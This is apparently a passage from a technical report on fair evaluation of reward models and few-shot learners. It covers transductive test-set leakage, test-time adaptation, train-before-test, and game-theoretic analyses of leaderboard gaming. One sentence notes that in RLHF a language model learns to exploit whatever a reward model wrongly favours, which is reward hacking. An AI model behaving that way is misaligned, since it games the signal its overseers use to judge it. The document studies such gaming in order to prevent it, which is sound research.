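However developers choose their settings, they should report every setting they tried and how they picked the final one, and they should score the final version on the test items only once. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), which combines several language model judges into a jury, is a good example of this last step. It splits its labelled data 60-20-20 into training, validation and test sets, chooses the jury's size and other settings on the validation set, and uses the locked test set only for the final configuration.

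## Methods that learn from unlabelled test inputs

A method can use no benchmark labels, choose its settings properly and still learn from the test set, because the unlabelled test inputs carry information too. Inductive methods predict each label from the adaptation examples and the one item in question. Transductive methods also use the other unlabelled test items. Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *TaskNorm*, write the difference like this, where D is the set of labelled examples, x a test input and y its label:

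$$\text{inductive: } p(y_i \mid x_i, D) \qquad\qquad \text{transductive: } p(y_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_m, D)$$

Both have the same label budget, so a paper has to state separately how many test inputs a method saw at once.

Access to unlabelled test inputs is realistic for some uses. A developer who filters 100,000 preference pairs for a training set already has all of them. But a service that ranks answers for one user at a time may have no batch to learn from, or may not be allowed to combine data from different users.

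### What unlabelled items give away

If the test items fall into clear groups, one labelled example can label a whole group. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Propagate Labels*, did this with a graph that links similar images, labelled and unlabelled. Let S hold the normalised similarities between images and Y the known labels, with zeros for the unlabelled images. The predictions F then spread through the graph step by step:

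$$F_{t+1} = \alpha S F_t + (1-\alpha) Y, \qquad F^* = (I - \alpha S)^{-1} Y$$

At each step, an image's label becomes a mixture of its neighbours' current labels and its own known label, if it has one. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions, and F* is the result after many steps. In a typical test with five classes and five labelled images per class, the graph has 25 labelled images and 75 unlabelled ones, so most of its information about the shape of the groups comes from the test images.

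Class proportions are a second source of information. If each class is known to contain a fifth of the test items, a method can correct predictions that put a third of them in one class. Some neural networks also mix information between items through their normalisation layers, which rescale each item using the mean and spread of the batch.

These methods also work on text. *Transductive Learning for Textual Few-Shot Classification in API-based Embedding Models* (2023) compares classifiers with 5 or 10 classes and 5 or 10 labelled texts per class. The best transductive method beat ordinary training on the labelled texts by 3.7 points on average. Another method, which only made the predictions on test items more confident, scored 15% with 10 classes and 10 labelled texts per class, against 48% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. A likely reason is that a model can become very confident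 by putting nearly everything in one class.

### The dispute over balanced test batches

Researchers in few-shot image classification have argued about transduction more than anyone else. They test a method on thousands of episodes. In each episode, the method gets a few labelled images of, say, five new classes, then classifies 75 unlabelled images, called queries, with exactly 15 per class by convention.

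Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, object that nobody can balance the queries without knowing their labels, and that leading transductive methods depend on this balance. One of them, PT-MAP, forces its predictions to give every class the same total weight. Another, TIM, rewards a high entropy of the predicted class proportions p̂. With K classes and u standing for equal proportions,

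$$H(\hat p) = \log K - D_{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, u)$$

so the reward is highest when the predictions spread evenly over the classes.

Two other papers indicate how much this knowledge helps. *A Maximum Log-Likelihood Method for Imbalanced Few-Shot Learning Tasks* (Hess and Ditzler, 2022) attributes most of PT-MAP's gain to the step that uses the balance. *Iterative label cleaning for transductive and semi-supervised few-shot learning* (Lazarou, Stathaki and Avrithis, 2020) measures the effect in its own method. With one labelled image per class, an inductive baseline scored 56.30%, label propagation raised this to 61.09%, and assuming classes of equal size raised it to 65.04%, so nearly half of the total gain came from the assumption. With five labelled images per class, label propagation alone didn't help (75.32%, against 75.59% for the baseline), but adding the balance assumption raised the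 score to 76.82%.

Veilleux and colleagues removed the balance by drawing new class proportions for each episode from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions, with all five parameters equal to 2. They kept the total at 75 queries, so a class has 15 queries on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. They averaged accuracy over 10,000 episodes. The table shows results on the mini-ImageNet dataset with a ResNet-18 network. The balanced scores are the new scores plus the published drops.

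| Method | 1 label per class, balanced | 1 label per class, varied | 5 labels per class, balanced | 5 labels per class, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot (inductive) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| PT-MAP | 76.9 | 60.1 | 85.3 | 67.1 |
| TIM | 71.8 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 79.8 |
| Entropy minimisation | 63.6 | 58.5 | 82.1 | 74.8 |
| LaplacianShot | 70.1 | 65.4 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| BD-CSPN | 69.4 | 67.0 | 82.0 | 80.2 |

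(SimpleShot's accuracy doesn't change significantly, because it classifies each query separately.)

With five labels per class, all five transductive methods beat SimpleShot on balanced episodes, but three of them fell behind it when the proportions varied. PT-MAP dropped from first place to last, largely because it puts exactly a fifth of the queries in each class and so must misplace some whenever the true proportions differ. Under this sampling scheme, even a perfect classifier with that constraint would average about 76% accuracy.

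The unlabelled queries were still useful. A version of TIM that Veilleux and colleagues designed to tolerate uneven classes scored 67.4% and 82.5% on the varied episodes, 4.4 and 2.4 points ahead of SimpleShot. They chose settings on validation episodes that also had varied proportions. This helped the original TIM too, which lost up to 20 points with its original weight on the balance term but only 4 to 5 with a lower weight. So part of transduction's apparent weakness comes from a setting that suits one kind of test.

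Besides having equal class proportions, standard episodes guarantee that the queries come from exactly the classes with labelled examples, as Martin, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets*. When they allowed up to 227 possible classes, with only a few present among the queries, the accuracy of seven leading transductive methods dropped.

Published tables often ranked inductive and transductive methods together without marking which was which. Lazarou and colleagues list several papers that did this and call the practice unfair because transductive methods benefit from the query data.

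### When test items share statistics

Sometimes a method is transductive because of a technical detail that nobody meant as part of the method. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, subtracts a mean μ from each internal value a and divides by a standard deviation σ:

$$a' = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

The constants γ and β come from training, and ε prevents division by zero. If the network computes μ and σ from the test batch, each prediction depends on the other items in that batch. MAML, a widely used meta-learning method that trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks, used test-batch statistics in its published evaluation.

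Nichol, Achiam and Schulman noticed this in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) when they compared MAML with their own method, Reptile. They tested transductive and inductive versions of Reptile. In the inductive version, the batch normalization statistics came from the labelled examples and a single test image.

| Method on mini-ImageNet, five classes | 1 label per class | 5 labels per class |
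|---|---|---|
| MAML, transductive | 48.70 | 63.11 |
| Reptile, inductive | 47.07 | 62.74 |
| Reptile, transductive | 49.97 | 65.99 |

MAML scores higher than inductive Reptile and lower than transductive Reptile with either one or five labels per class. With one label, both gaps are smaller than MAML's margin of error of 1.84 points. With five labels, transductive Reptile's lead of 2.88 points is well outside the margin, but Reptile leads only when both methods share statistics between test images.

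Bronskill and colleagues tested one MAML network with three kinds of test batch. With five classes and five labelled images per class, its accuracy was 59.7% when all the test images came together, 30.3% when they came one at a time and 27.2% when each batch held a single class, compared with 20% for guessing.

The 29-point gap overstates how much information the test images supplied about labels, because the network had trained with statistics from full batches and could not work properly without them. Bronskill and colleagues also trained MAML with TaskNorm, a replacement layer that uses only the labelled examples and the current test item. This version scored 58.7% regardless of how the test images arrived. The gap between it and the transductive version with full batches is a better estimate of the advantage of seeing the whole batch. That gap is 1.0 point with five labels per class and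 3.1 points with one. On a larger and more varied benchmark, TaskNorm did better on average than the transductive layer. Bronskill and colleagues conclude that papers must state when a method is transductive.

In reward models built on language models, the score of one test input rarely depends on the other test inputs, because language models normally use layers that normalise each position in the text separately. A developer can reintroduce this dependence, for instance by subtracting the average activation of the test set before applying a steering vector, or by standardising the scores within each section of a benchmark.

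### From rotated images to test-time training on puzzles

Test-time training goes further than sharing statistics and updates the model's weights during the evaluation. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version from 2020. Developers first train an image classifier on two tasks together, recognising the object and predicting how far the image has been rotated. At test time the object's label is unknown, but a computer can rotate the image by a known amount, which provides the correct answer for the second task. Training on the rotation task adjusts the features that both tasks share.

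The method can adapt to a single image (inductive) or keep learning from a stream of test images (transductive). Rusak and colleagues decline to compare their batch methods with MEMO, which adapts to each image alone, because the comparison would be unfair to MEMO. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compare twenty methods on medical images in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, and note that researchers still have not agreed on whether a fair protocol should let a method accumulate statistics across test samples.

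Researchers have applied the idea to language models in a form that uses labelled examples. ARC is a set of puzzles in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A developer can hold back one demonstration at a time as a test, and create more practice material by rotating the grids and swapping their colours. The model trains on this material without seeing the answer to the new grid, then solves the puzzle. Its original weights are restored before the next one.

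Training on a puzzle's demonstrations is fair in one important sense, because every solver gets the same demonstrations. A model that only reads them in its prompt has the same information but uses less computation. ARC Prize, which runs competitions on these puzzles, allowed this kind of training in its 2024 competition, and several leading entries used it. Rules can change between rounds and between versions of the puzzles, so anyone citing a score should name the round.

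Test-time reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model answers each test question many times, and the training procedure treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it. The model never sees the true labels, but it has trained on the test questions, so its score should not be listed alongside those of models that saw each question once. Evaluators can also use this method to give several models the same preparation before comparing them.

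| Method | Training material at test time | Learns from other test items | Permitted by the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation training, one image | the image itself | no | depends on the protocol |
| Rotation training, stream | earlier test images too | yes | depends on the protocol |
| Training on ARC demonstrations | labelled pairs supplied with the puzzle | no | accepted by ARC Prize in 2024 |
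| Test-time reinforcement learning | test questions and the model's own answers | usually | check, and report separately |

Majority votes suit mathematics questions better than preference pairs. Wrong answers to a mathematics question tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win with 30% of the votes if no wrong answer gets more than 10%. A preference pair has only two possible verdicts, so the majority is right only when the judge already tends to get that pair right. Training on the votes would make the judge more consistent, including in its mistakes. On PreferenceHack's length split, GPT-4o would vote for the longer, worse summary nearly every time, so training on unlabelled pairs would reinforce a bias that a few labels could reverse.

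### Choosing settings without labels at test time

Test-time adaptation methods are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and developers have no labelled test data for tuning those settings. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) found that most papers in the field list their final settings without explaining how they were chosen. The researchers ran seven methods on five image datasets, tried 8 or 16 combinations of settings for nearly every method, and used several rules to choose among the combinations.

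The next table compares four of the methods on ImageNet-C, a set of blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photos. The unadapted network classifies 17.97% of them correctly. TENT makes the network more confident on test images. EATA does the same but skips unreliable or redundant images and limits how much the weights can change. AdaContrast trains the whole network to treat altered copies of an image alike, and MEMO restarts from the original network for every image.

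| Rule for choosing settings | TENT | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident predictions | 1.52 | 1.96 | 33.29 | 22.55 |
| Most stable predictions on altered images | 29.79 | 23.39 | 3.90 | 24.37 |
| Accuracy on the original kind of image | 27.98 | 28.87 | 33.29 | 24.17 |
| Accuracy on a different dataset | 31.08 | 14.60 | 31.81 | 23.93 |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.29 | 32.25 | 31.81 | 23.59 |
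| Oracle selection | 31.37 | 35.98 | 33.29 | 25.01 |

EATA ranks first with oracle selection, but AdaContrast beats it by more than four points when settings are chosen by accuracy on the original kind of image. With settings from a different dataset, EATA does worse than the unadapted network. The worst results come from choosing a method's settings by the quantity it already optimises. TENT and EATA train for confidence, and the settings that make them most confident leave them nearly useless. Much the same happens to AdaContrast when its settings are chosen for stability.

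With a hundred labels, the result was usually within about a point of oracle selection, though EATA still fell 3.7 points short. Those labels count towards the label budget.

Good settings can also stop working when the test gets longer. Cygert and colleagues repeated one test sequence ten times and gave TENT the settings that did best on another dataset. It scored 28.68%, against 60.36% with oracle selection. On the standard-length sequence, TENT with settings chosen the same way scored less than a point below oracle selection. Sometimes there is little to gain from adapting at all. On DomainNet-126, a dataset of photos, paintings and drawings, six of the seven methods scored below the unadapted network even with oracle selection.

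For a reward model that adapts at test time, the safest choice is to fix the settings on another benchmark and also report the unadapted model's score. Confidence is a poor guide for choosing settings, since a judge that always picks the first answer can be extremely confident. The developer should also fix the length of the test stream in advance, and try a longer stream as well.

### What a batch of preference pairs reveals

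Preference benchmarks can also have balanced classes. When a judge compares two answers in one prompt, the evaluator normally shuffles their order, so the first answer is right about half the time. A transductive method can use this balance to correct a judge that favours the first position. It ranks all the pairs by how strongly the judge prefers the first answer, then chooses the first answer only in the top half. This is a mild advantage, because developers can shuffle their own pairs too. It is also mostly unnecessary, because evaluators can run the judge on each pair in both orders and average the results, without using any other pair.

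Repeated answers in a test batch can reveal which answer is correct. Suppose an evaluator splits a four-answer RewardBench 2 item into three pairs, each with the correct answer and one of the wrong ones. If all three pairs are in the same batch, the correct answer appears three times and each wrong answer once. A rule that picks the answer that appears more often gets every pair right without using the question. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping all four answers together or by allowing only one pair per item in a batch.

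Some XSTest pairs in the original RewardBench also share a stock refusal. A method can't tell from the repetition whether the refusal is right or wrong, but a single label would show which it is for every pair that contains it.

Unlabelled test inputs reveal the most about the labels when the correct and incorrect answers come from recognisably different writers. RewardBench's mathematics pairs set correct human solutions against incorrect ones by GPT-4, so a method could sort the solutions into two groups by style alone. It could then ask a judge about each pair, see which group wins more often, and choose that group's solution in every pair. If the sorting were perfect, this vote would raise GPT-4 Turbo's score from 67.3% to 100% with a label budget of zero, and lower the Beaver reward model's score from 8.7% to 0%.

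Neither change would have anything to do with mathematics. The recipe checks described earlier look for labels from which a method can learn who wrote the right answers, but here the method separates the writers using the inputs and needs the judge only to choose between them. Sorting and voting is therefore a useful baseline for any transductive reward model. If it does as well as the new method, the new method may have learned little from the batch beyond the recipe.

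Galatolo and Beloucif have applied label propagation to preference data. Whether such a method is transductive depends on where its unlabelled pairs come from. If they come from a separate pool, the method is semi-supervised and its test score is inductive. If they are the test pairs, the score should be compared with other transductive results, and the baselines need access to the same unlabelled pairs.

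### Testing for dependence on the batch

An evaluator can find out whether a method relies on other test items by scoring the same items in three ways:

1. Score every item alone, and restore the model's original weights and statistics before the next one.
2. Score the items in random batches of a fixed size, and repeat this with several shuffles.
3. Score them in unbalanced batches. In half of the batches the first answer is right 80% of the time, and in the other half 20% of the time. Separate runs can vary the mix of benchmark sections or of answer writers.

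Every run should contain the same items, with each item's answers in the same order, so that a difference in accuracy cannot come from harder items. The unadapted model should also be tested in all three runs. Its score may move by the 1 to 3% that Lambert attributed to details such as batch size. Only a change larger than this, or one the unadapted model doesn't share, is evidence that the method depends on the batch.

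In a hypothetical example, a judge scores the claim "the first answer is better". Its scores average +1 when the first answer is right and −1 when the second is right, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. A position bias then adds 1 to every score, and the judge picks the first answer whenever the total is above zero.

| Method | One at a time | Random batches | Unbalanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
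| Judge as it is | 73.9 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| First answer wins in the top half of each batch | no verdict possible | 84.1 | 68.3 |
| Average of both orders | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

(The figures assume large batches, and that reading a pair in the other order changes only the effect of the bias.)

The batch rule gains ten points in random batches but loses more than five in unbalanced ones. Its accuracy in the unbalanced batches cannot exceed 70%, because it assigns half of the pairs to each position when the true split is 80 to 20. Averaging over both orders of each pair gives the same benefit without using the batch. An evaluator who compared the batch rule only with the plain judge would therefore attribute to the batch a gain that any method could get by averaging.

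A large drop in score when items come one at a time is harder to interpret, as the MAML experiment showed. The method may depend on information from the batch, or its developers may just have built it to expect one. To find out which, the evaluator can compare the original with a version that takes its statistics from the adaptation examples. If the new version does about as well, it is the better one to report, because it can be compared directly with ordinary reward models. If it does clearly worse, the original's score belongs in a separate row that states the batch size and the mix of items, next to a baseline that had the same batches.

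## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

An evaluator can keep test items away from a method during a comparison, but can't control what a model's developers did months earlier. The developers may have trained the model on thousands of questions in the benchmark's style without using any of its items. Researchers disagree about what to call this. The Stanford researchers who released the HELM evaluation framework in 2022 counted exposure to the evaluation distribution as contamination. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explained why it replaced its leaderboard in 2024, it similarly listed training on "data very similar to benchmark data" as a sign of contamination.

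Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training, such as adding question-and-answer data or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They argue that this confounds comparisons, though they don't consider it malpractice, and they doubt that anyone can reliably detect or forbid it. They propose giving every model the same task-specific training before scoring it, a method later papers call train-before-test or tune-before-test.

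Under the stricter definition of contamination, few-shot reward models are deliberately contaminated, because they learn from the benchmark's own distribution. The other definition accepts their scores if competing models get the same examples. This is more practical, since nearly every judge has trained on some preference data and outsiders rarely know how much of it resembles the benchmark.

### How equal training removed a 19-point lead

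Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have had no separate training in following instructions, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They modelled accuracy A as a function of C, the amount of computation used to train each model:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

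r is the accuracy of guessing, c_e is the threshold at which a model starts to beat guessing, α is the gain from more computation after that, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The cutoff is November 2023 because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Moving the date by two months in either direction gave similar results.

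They then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and some that had scored at chance gained more than ten points. The newer models' lead disappeared on both benchmarks.

A control experiment supports the explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which gave the copies a slightly larger lead over the originals than the newer models had. When they then trained both the copies and the originals further on the same data, this lead disappeared too. The procedure can therefore remove an advantage known to come from task training.

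Another experiment shows that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions and had probably not memorised MMLU. The usual versions of ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations to complete) measure the probability a model assigns to each answer, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead on these versions. When the researchers listed the options as A to D, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions removed that lead. Format matters for judges too, since Qwen scored far better on RewardBench when it gave its verdict in words.

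The evidence is weaker for the claim that newer and older models differ in no other way. In a related analysis, the estimated direct effect of being newer on GSM8K scores was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a difference of up to six points in either direction would fit the data. The MMLU estimate is more precise, at −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9.

Equal training also removed less of the newer models' lead on some harder benchmarks. The lead vanished on GPQA and MuSR, but shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, whereas most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. An evaluator who trains judges on pairs and then tests them on RewardBench 2's four-answer items could run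 into the same problem.

### Do rankings agree better after training?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models from six families across 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark (1,464 combinations), using up to 50,000 training examples. They trained with LoRA for five epochs (passes through the data) at each of three learning rates and kept the checkpoint that did best on up to 1,000 validation examples. By this report's definition, the label budget was up to 51,000.

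Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks. It is 1 if they put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. The average tau rose from 0.52 under direct evaluation to 0.76 after training. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

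Higher agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more correct. Training could remove differences in preparation, as intended, but it could also hide real specialisation. A model trained heavily on mathematics may be the better choice for someone who needs mathematics today. After training, one underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rises with the amount of computation used in pretraining, so the procedure may partly be measuring model size and pretraining computation. Zhang and colleagues also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with training, and this probably makes train-before-test look somewhat more reliable.

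There is one good argument that the agreement is more than a by-product of fine-tuning. Ranking base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning gave nearly the same order as ranking them by benchmark scores after it, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, which are the usual choice for judging, the average tau was only 0.51.

Zhang and colleagues would keep direct evaluation, which they regard as the right measure of whether a model is ready to deploy. They see train-before-test as a measure of what the model could achieve after adaptation.

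### One labelled example and the test questions

Many benchmarks have no training set, so Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use reinforcement learning to train each model first on one labelled example and then, with majority-vote rewards, on the unlabelled test questions. The method uses only one label, but it is transductive, meaning that the models train on the same questions they are tested on.

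Wang and Heckel gave the same preparation to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to versions that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the scores that earlier papers reported, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After the preparation, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead, so the procedure does not simply make all models equal.

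Part of the 27-point change may come from differences in testing rather than from training. The scores before preparation came from other papers, while Wang and Heckel ran the later tests themselves with their own prompt and a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. That limit can cut off answers from models that reason at length, which would also shrink the lead. Rerunning the unprepared models under the same conditions would separate the effect of training from the effect of the test setup.

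Training on the test questions could also make a model fit those particular questions. Wang and Heckel checked this by splitting the 500 problems of MATH500 in half, training eleven models on one half and comparing their accuracy on both. Accuracy on the unseen half was only slightly lower. An evaluator could use the same split to compare models and report only accuracy on the unseen half, so that no model is scored on questions it trained on.

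Fine-tuning on labelled data gave much less stable results in their tests. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four datasets supplied the 1,000 training examples. With the new method, it varied by less than one point across three random choices of the labelled example. These figures are not directly comparable, because four datasets from different sources differ much more than three examples from one benchmark. Still, the 16-point difference suggests that when models are fine-tuned on a single dataset, their reported order may depend on which dataset was used.

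The method transfers poorly to reward models. A reward model that outputs one number gives a response the same score every time, so it produces no votes to count. A language model judge produces varied verdicts, but majority votes on preference pairs reinforce its biases, so correcting them depends heavily on the single label. In Wang and Heckel's test on medical cases, a model trained without the labelled example learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. A judge could similarly learn always to choose the first answer. On PreferenceHack's length split, one labelled pair might be enough to turn a preference for long answers into one for short answers, and the votes would then push the score towards 100%.

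### What leaderboards encourage developers to do

Equal training could also change how developers behave before they submit a model. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analyse this as a game in *Leaderboard Incentives*. The benchmark's designer first decides how much training Δ to give every submitted model. The developers see Δ, then all choose at the same time how much benchmark training e to do themselves. A model of quality θ then scores v(θ, e + Δ). Its developer incurs a cost c(e) and receives a reward R that depends only on the model's rank. The designer wants a ranking that reflects the models' quality but does not know it, whereas the developers know the quality of every model.

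A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own. An invented example with two developers shows why there may be none. First place is worth 10 and second place nothing, and the developer of the weaker model can overtake the other by spending 2 on benchmark training:

1. The weaker model's developer spends 2 and moves into first place, for a net gain of 8.
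2. The other developer trains on the benchmark too and regains the lead, which makes overtaking more expensive.
3. They go on outbidding each other until overtaking would cost the weaker model's developer more than 10, so that developer stops and spends nothing.
4. The winner no longer needs all that training and cuts it to save money, which makes overtaking cheap again.

If the designer's training raises the initial cost of overtaking from 2 to 12, the weaker model's developer has no reason to start, and the other has no reason to defend. Neither does any extra training, and the better model stays first. For a whole leaderboard, this works if for every rank r below the first

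$$c(e_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

where e_r is the extra training that the model at rank r needs to overtake the one above it. The abstract of *Leaderboard Incentives* states that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, but the theorem is narrower. An equilibrium is missing only if this condition fails for at least one rank. The theorem also assumes that each developer picks one definite amount of training, so it leaves open whether there would be an equilibrium if developers could randomise.

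Training by the designer tends to restore the condition because each additional example helps less than the one before. Enough of it produces a unique equilibrium that ranks models by quality, under these assumptions:

- At equal training, a better model scores higher.
- Extra training helps less and less, and scores level off.
- The extra training that a weaker model needs to match a better one does not shrink as the target score rises.
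- All developers face the same cost function, or multiples of it, and each additional unit of training costs at least as much as the last.
- Ties do not favour the weaker model.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt checked the assumptions about scores with five sizes of Qwen2.5 on nine benchmarks. On Winogrande, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking if the designer provided no training. If the designer first trained every model for 3,000 steps (24,000 examples), changing the ranking would take an estimated 384,668 extra steps. The results are more credible as evidence that shared training makes the ranking harder to change than as a measure of how much harder. The measurements stop at 3,000 steps, so the larger estimate comes from extending the fitted curves more than a hundredfold. The models also differ widely in size, whereas neighbours on a real leaderboard may be almost equally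 good and much easier to overtake.

PreferenceHack violates the assumption that better models stay ahead when all models get equal training. On its length split, reversing both models' verdicts would put zero-shot Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is a much better judge on RewardBench. When a shortcut determines the label, the model that follows it most consistently can score highest after equal training. A benchmark designer has to remove strong shortcuts before the theorem is useful.

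Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on the reward scheme. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume that developers are rewarded for their win rate against other models instead of their rank. A small improvement then raises the reward slightly, with no sudden jump when one model overtakes another. Under this scheme, an equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish quickly enough, even if the designer does not train the models. Developers still invest in such an equilibrium, so stability alone does not mean that they have stopped preparing for the benchmark.

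The way a benchmark combines its scores also affects how easily a developer can win by preparing for only part of it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, a typical model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 if it averaged win rates against other models. Reward model benchmarks usually average scores over only a few sections. If RewardBench 2's six domains were weighted equally, a 12-point gain in Safety alone would raise the overall score by two points.

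### What to hold equal when comparing reward models

The experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wang and Heckel do not include a reward model benchmark. Their results concern questions with a correct answer, while preference labels also depend on a standard that can differ from one dataset to the next. To apply their approach to reward models, an evaluator first has to decide what the comparison is about:

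| Question | Keep the same | Let vary |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is the best one to adapt? | labels, training procedure, number of settings tried | the model |
| Which adaptation method is better? | model, labels, number of settings tried | the procedure |
| Which complete system should someone with these labels use? | labels and the effort spent on tuning | model and procedure |

Zhang and colleagues answer the question in the top row. The middle row is usually the right comparison for a paper that introduces an adaptation method, such as Chai and colleagues' comparison of Activation RMs with LoRA on the same Qwen model. Their comparison with GPT-4o fits none of the rows because it changes the model, the procedure and the labels together. Giving GPT-4o the same labels would move the comparison to the bottom row. It would then show which system works better, but not whether activation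 steering or the underlying model explains the difference.

Even with the same data, models cannot all be trained in exactly the same way. A reward model with a numerical output learns to widen the gap between two scores, while a language model judge learns to produce the right verdict. A learning rate that suits one model may also damage another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to lower the rate for several models, including Llama 3 8B, because fine-tuning had made them less accurate. The fairest rule is to give every model the same labels and the same number of settings to try, and to choose among those settings using validation data.

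**Choosing the training data.** Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, but RewardBench has no training set, so the data would have to come from elsewhere. The ARC and HellaSwag results suggest that data from other sources can work if the task is the same. But for a reward model, the task includes the standard for a good answer. Nandakishore's outside pairs, for instance, made a judge better on RewardBench 2 but worse on RewardBench. An evaluator who used one outside dataset might rank models by how well that dataset suits them. It is safer to repeat the comparison with two or three datasets and report whether the ranking changes.

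Training every model on the same labels makes them comparable only if there are enough labels to outweigh their earlier differences. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' direct evaluation, every model had five worked examples in its prompt, yet the newer models still led by 7 and 19 points.

Suppose two reward models are equally good, but one has already trained on 10,000 examples like those in the benchmark. Suppose also that the accuracy of both is 50 + 5 log₁₀(1 + e), where e is the total number of such examples they have seen:

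| Examples given to both | Model without earlier training | Model with earlier training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| 32 | 57.6 | 70.0 | 12.4 |
| 10,000 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 0.2 |

Giving each model 32 examples equalises the label budget but leaves most of the better-prepared model's advantage. To remove nearly all of it, the evaluator must supply at least as many examples as that model has already seen. Real models may need fewer, since twelve examples per section accounted for most of Qwen's gain from activation steering on RewardBench. A few examples probably equalise knowledge of the answer format quite well, but knowledge of the benchmark's preferences much less well. An equal small budget is still the right condition for a user who has only 32 labels, but it does not show which model would be better if both had the same prior preparation.

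Outsiders cannot fine-tune some closed commercial models. Zhang and colleagues consider this the provider's problem and hope that train-before-test will encourage providers to allow fine-tuning. An evaluator who needs an answer now can put the same labelled examples, or a written instruction derived from them, into every model's prompt, including those of the open models. The results for these equally prepared models go in one column, and those for the fine-tuned open models go in another, where the closed model has no entry. If an open model beats the closed one only when fine-tuned, its lead may come from access to the weights, which is a real advantage for users but not evidence of better judgement.

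Equal training removes one model's advantage from knowing a shortcut by teaching it to every model. This makes the comparison fairer but may make it much less informative. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 60% of test items, and two models get 80% and 70% of the remaining items right. Once both have learned the shortcut, they score 92% and 88%, so their ten-point difference in judgement shrinks to four points in the overall scores. If the shortcut works on every test item, the difference disappears. An evaluator should therefore combine train-before-test with a test on held-out subsets where the shortcut no longer works.

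A fine-tuned reward model is no longer the one that users can download. Training on one benchmark may make it a worse judge of other prompts, and its score on that benchmark would not show this. This matters in RLHF, where the language model keeps producing new kinds of answers and learns to exploit whatever the reward model wrongly favours. Chen, Zhang and Hardt also caution that tuning may make it harder to distinguish how well a model generalises from how well it adapts. To measure the loss, the evaluator can score the original and fine-tuned models on another benchmark that was not used in training. A model that gains five points on the first benchmark but loses five on the second is a poor choice for general use, even if it ranks first after training.

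### A train-before-test experiment on RewardBench 2

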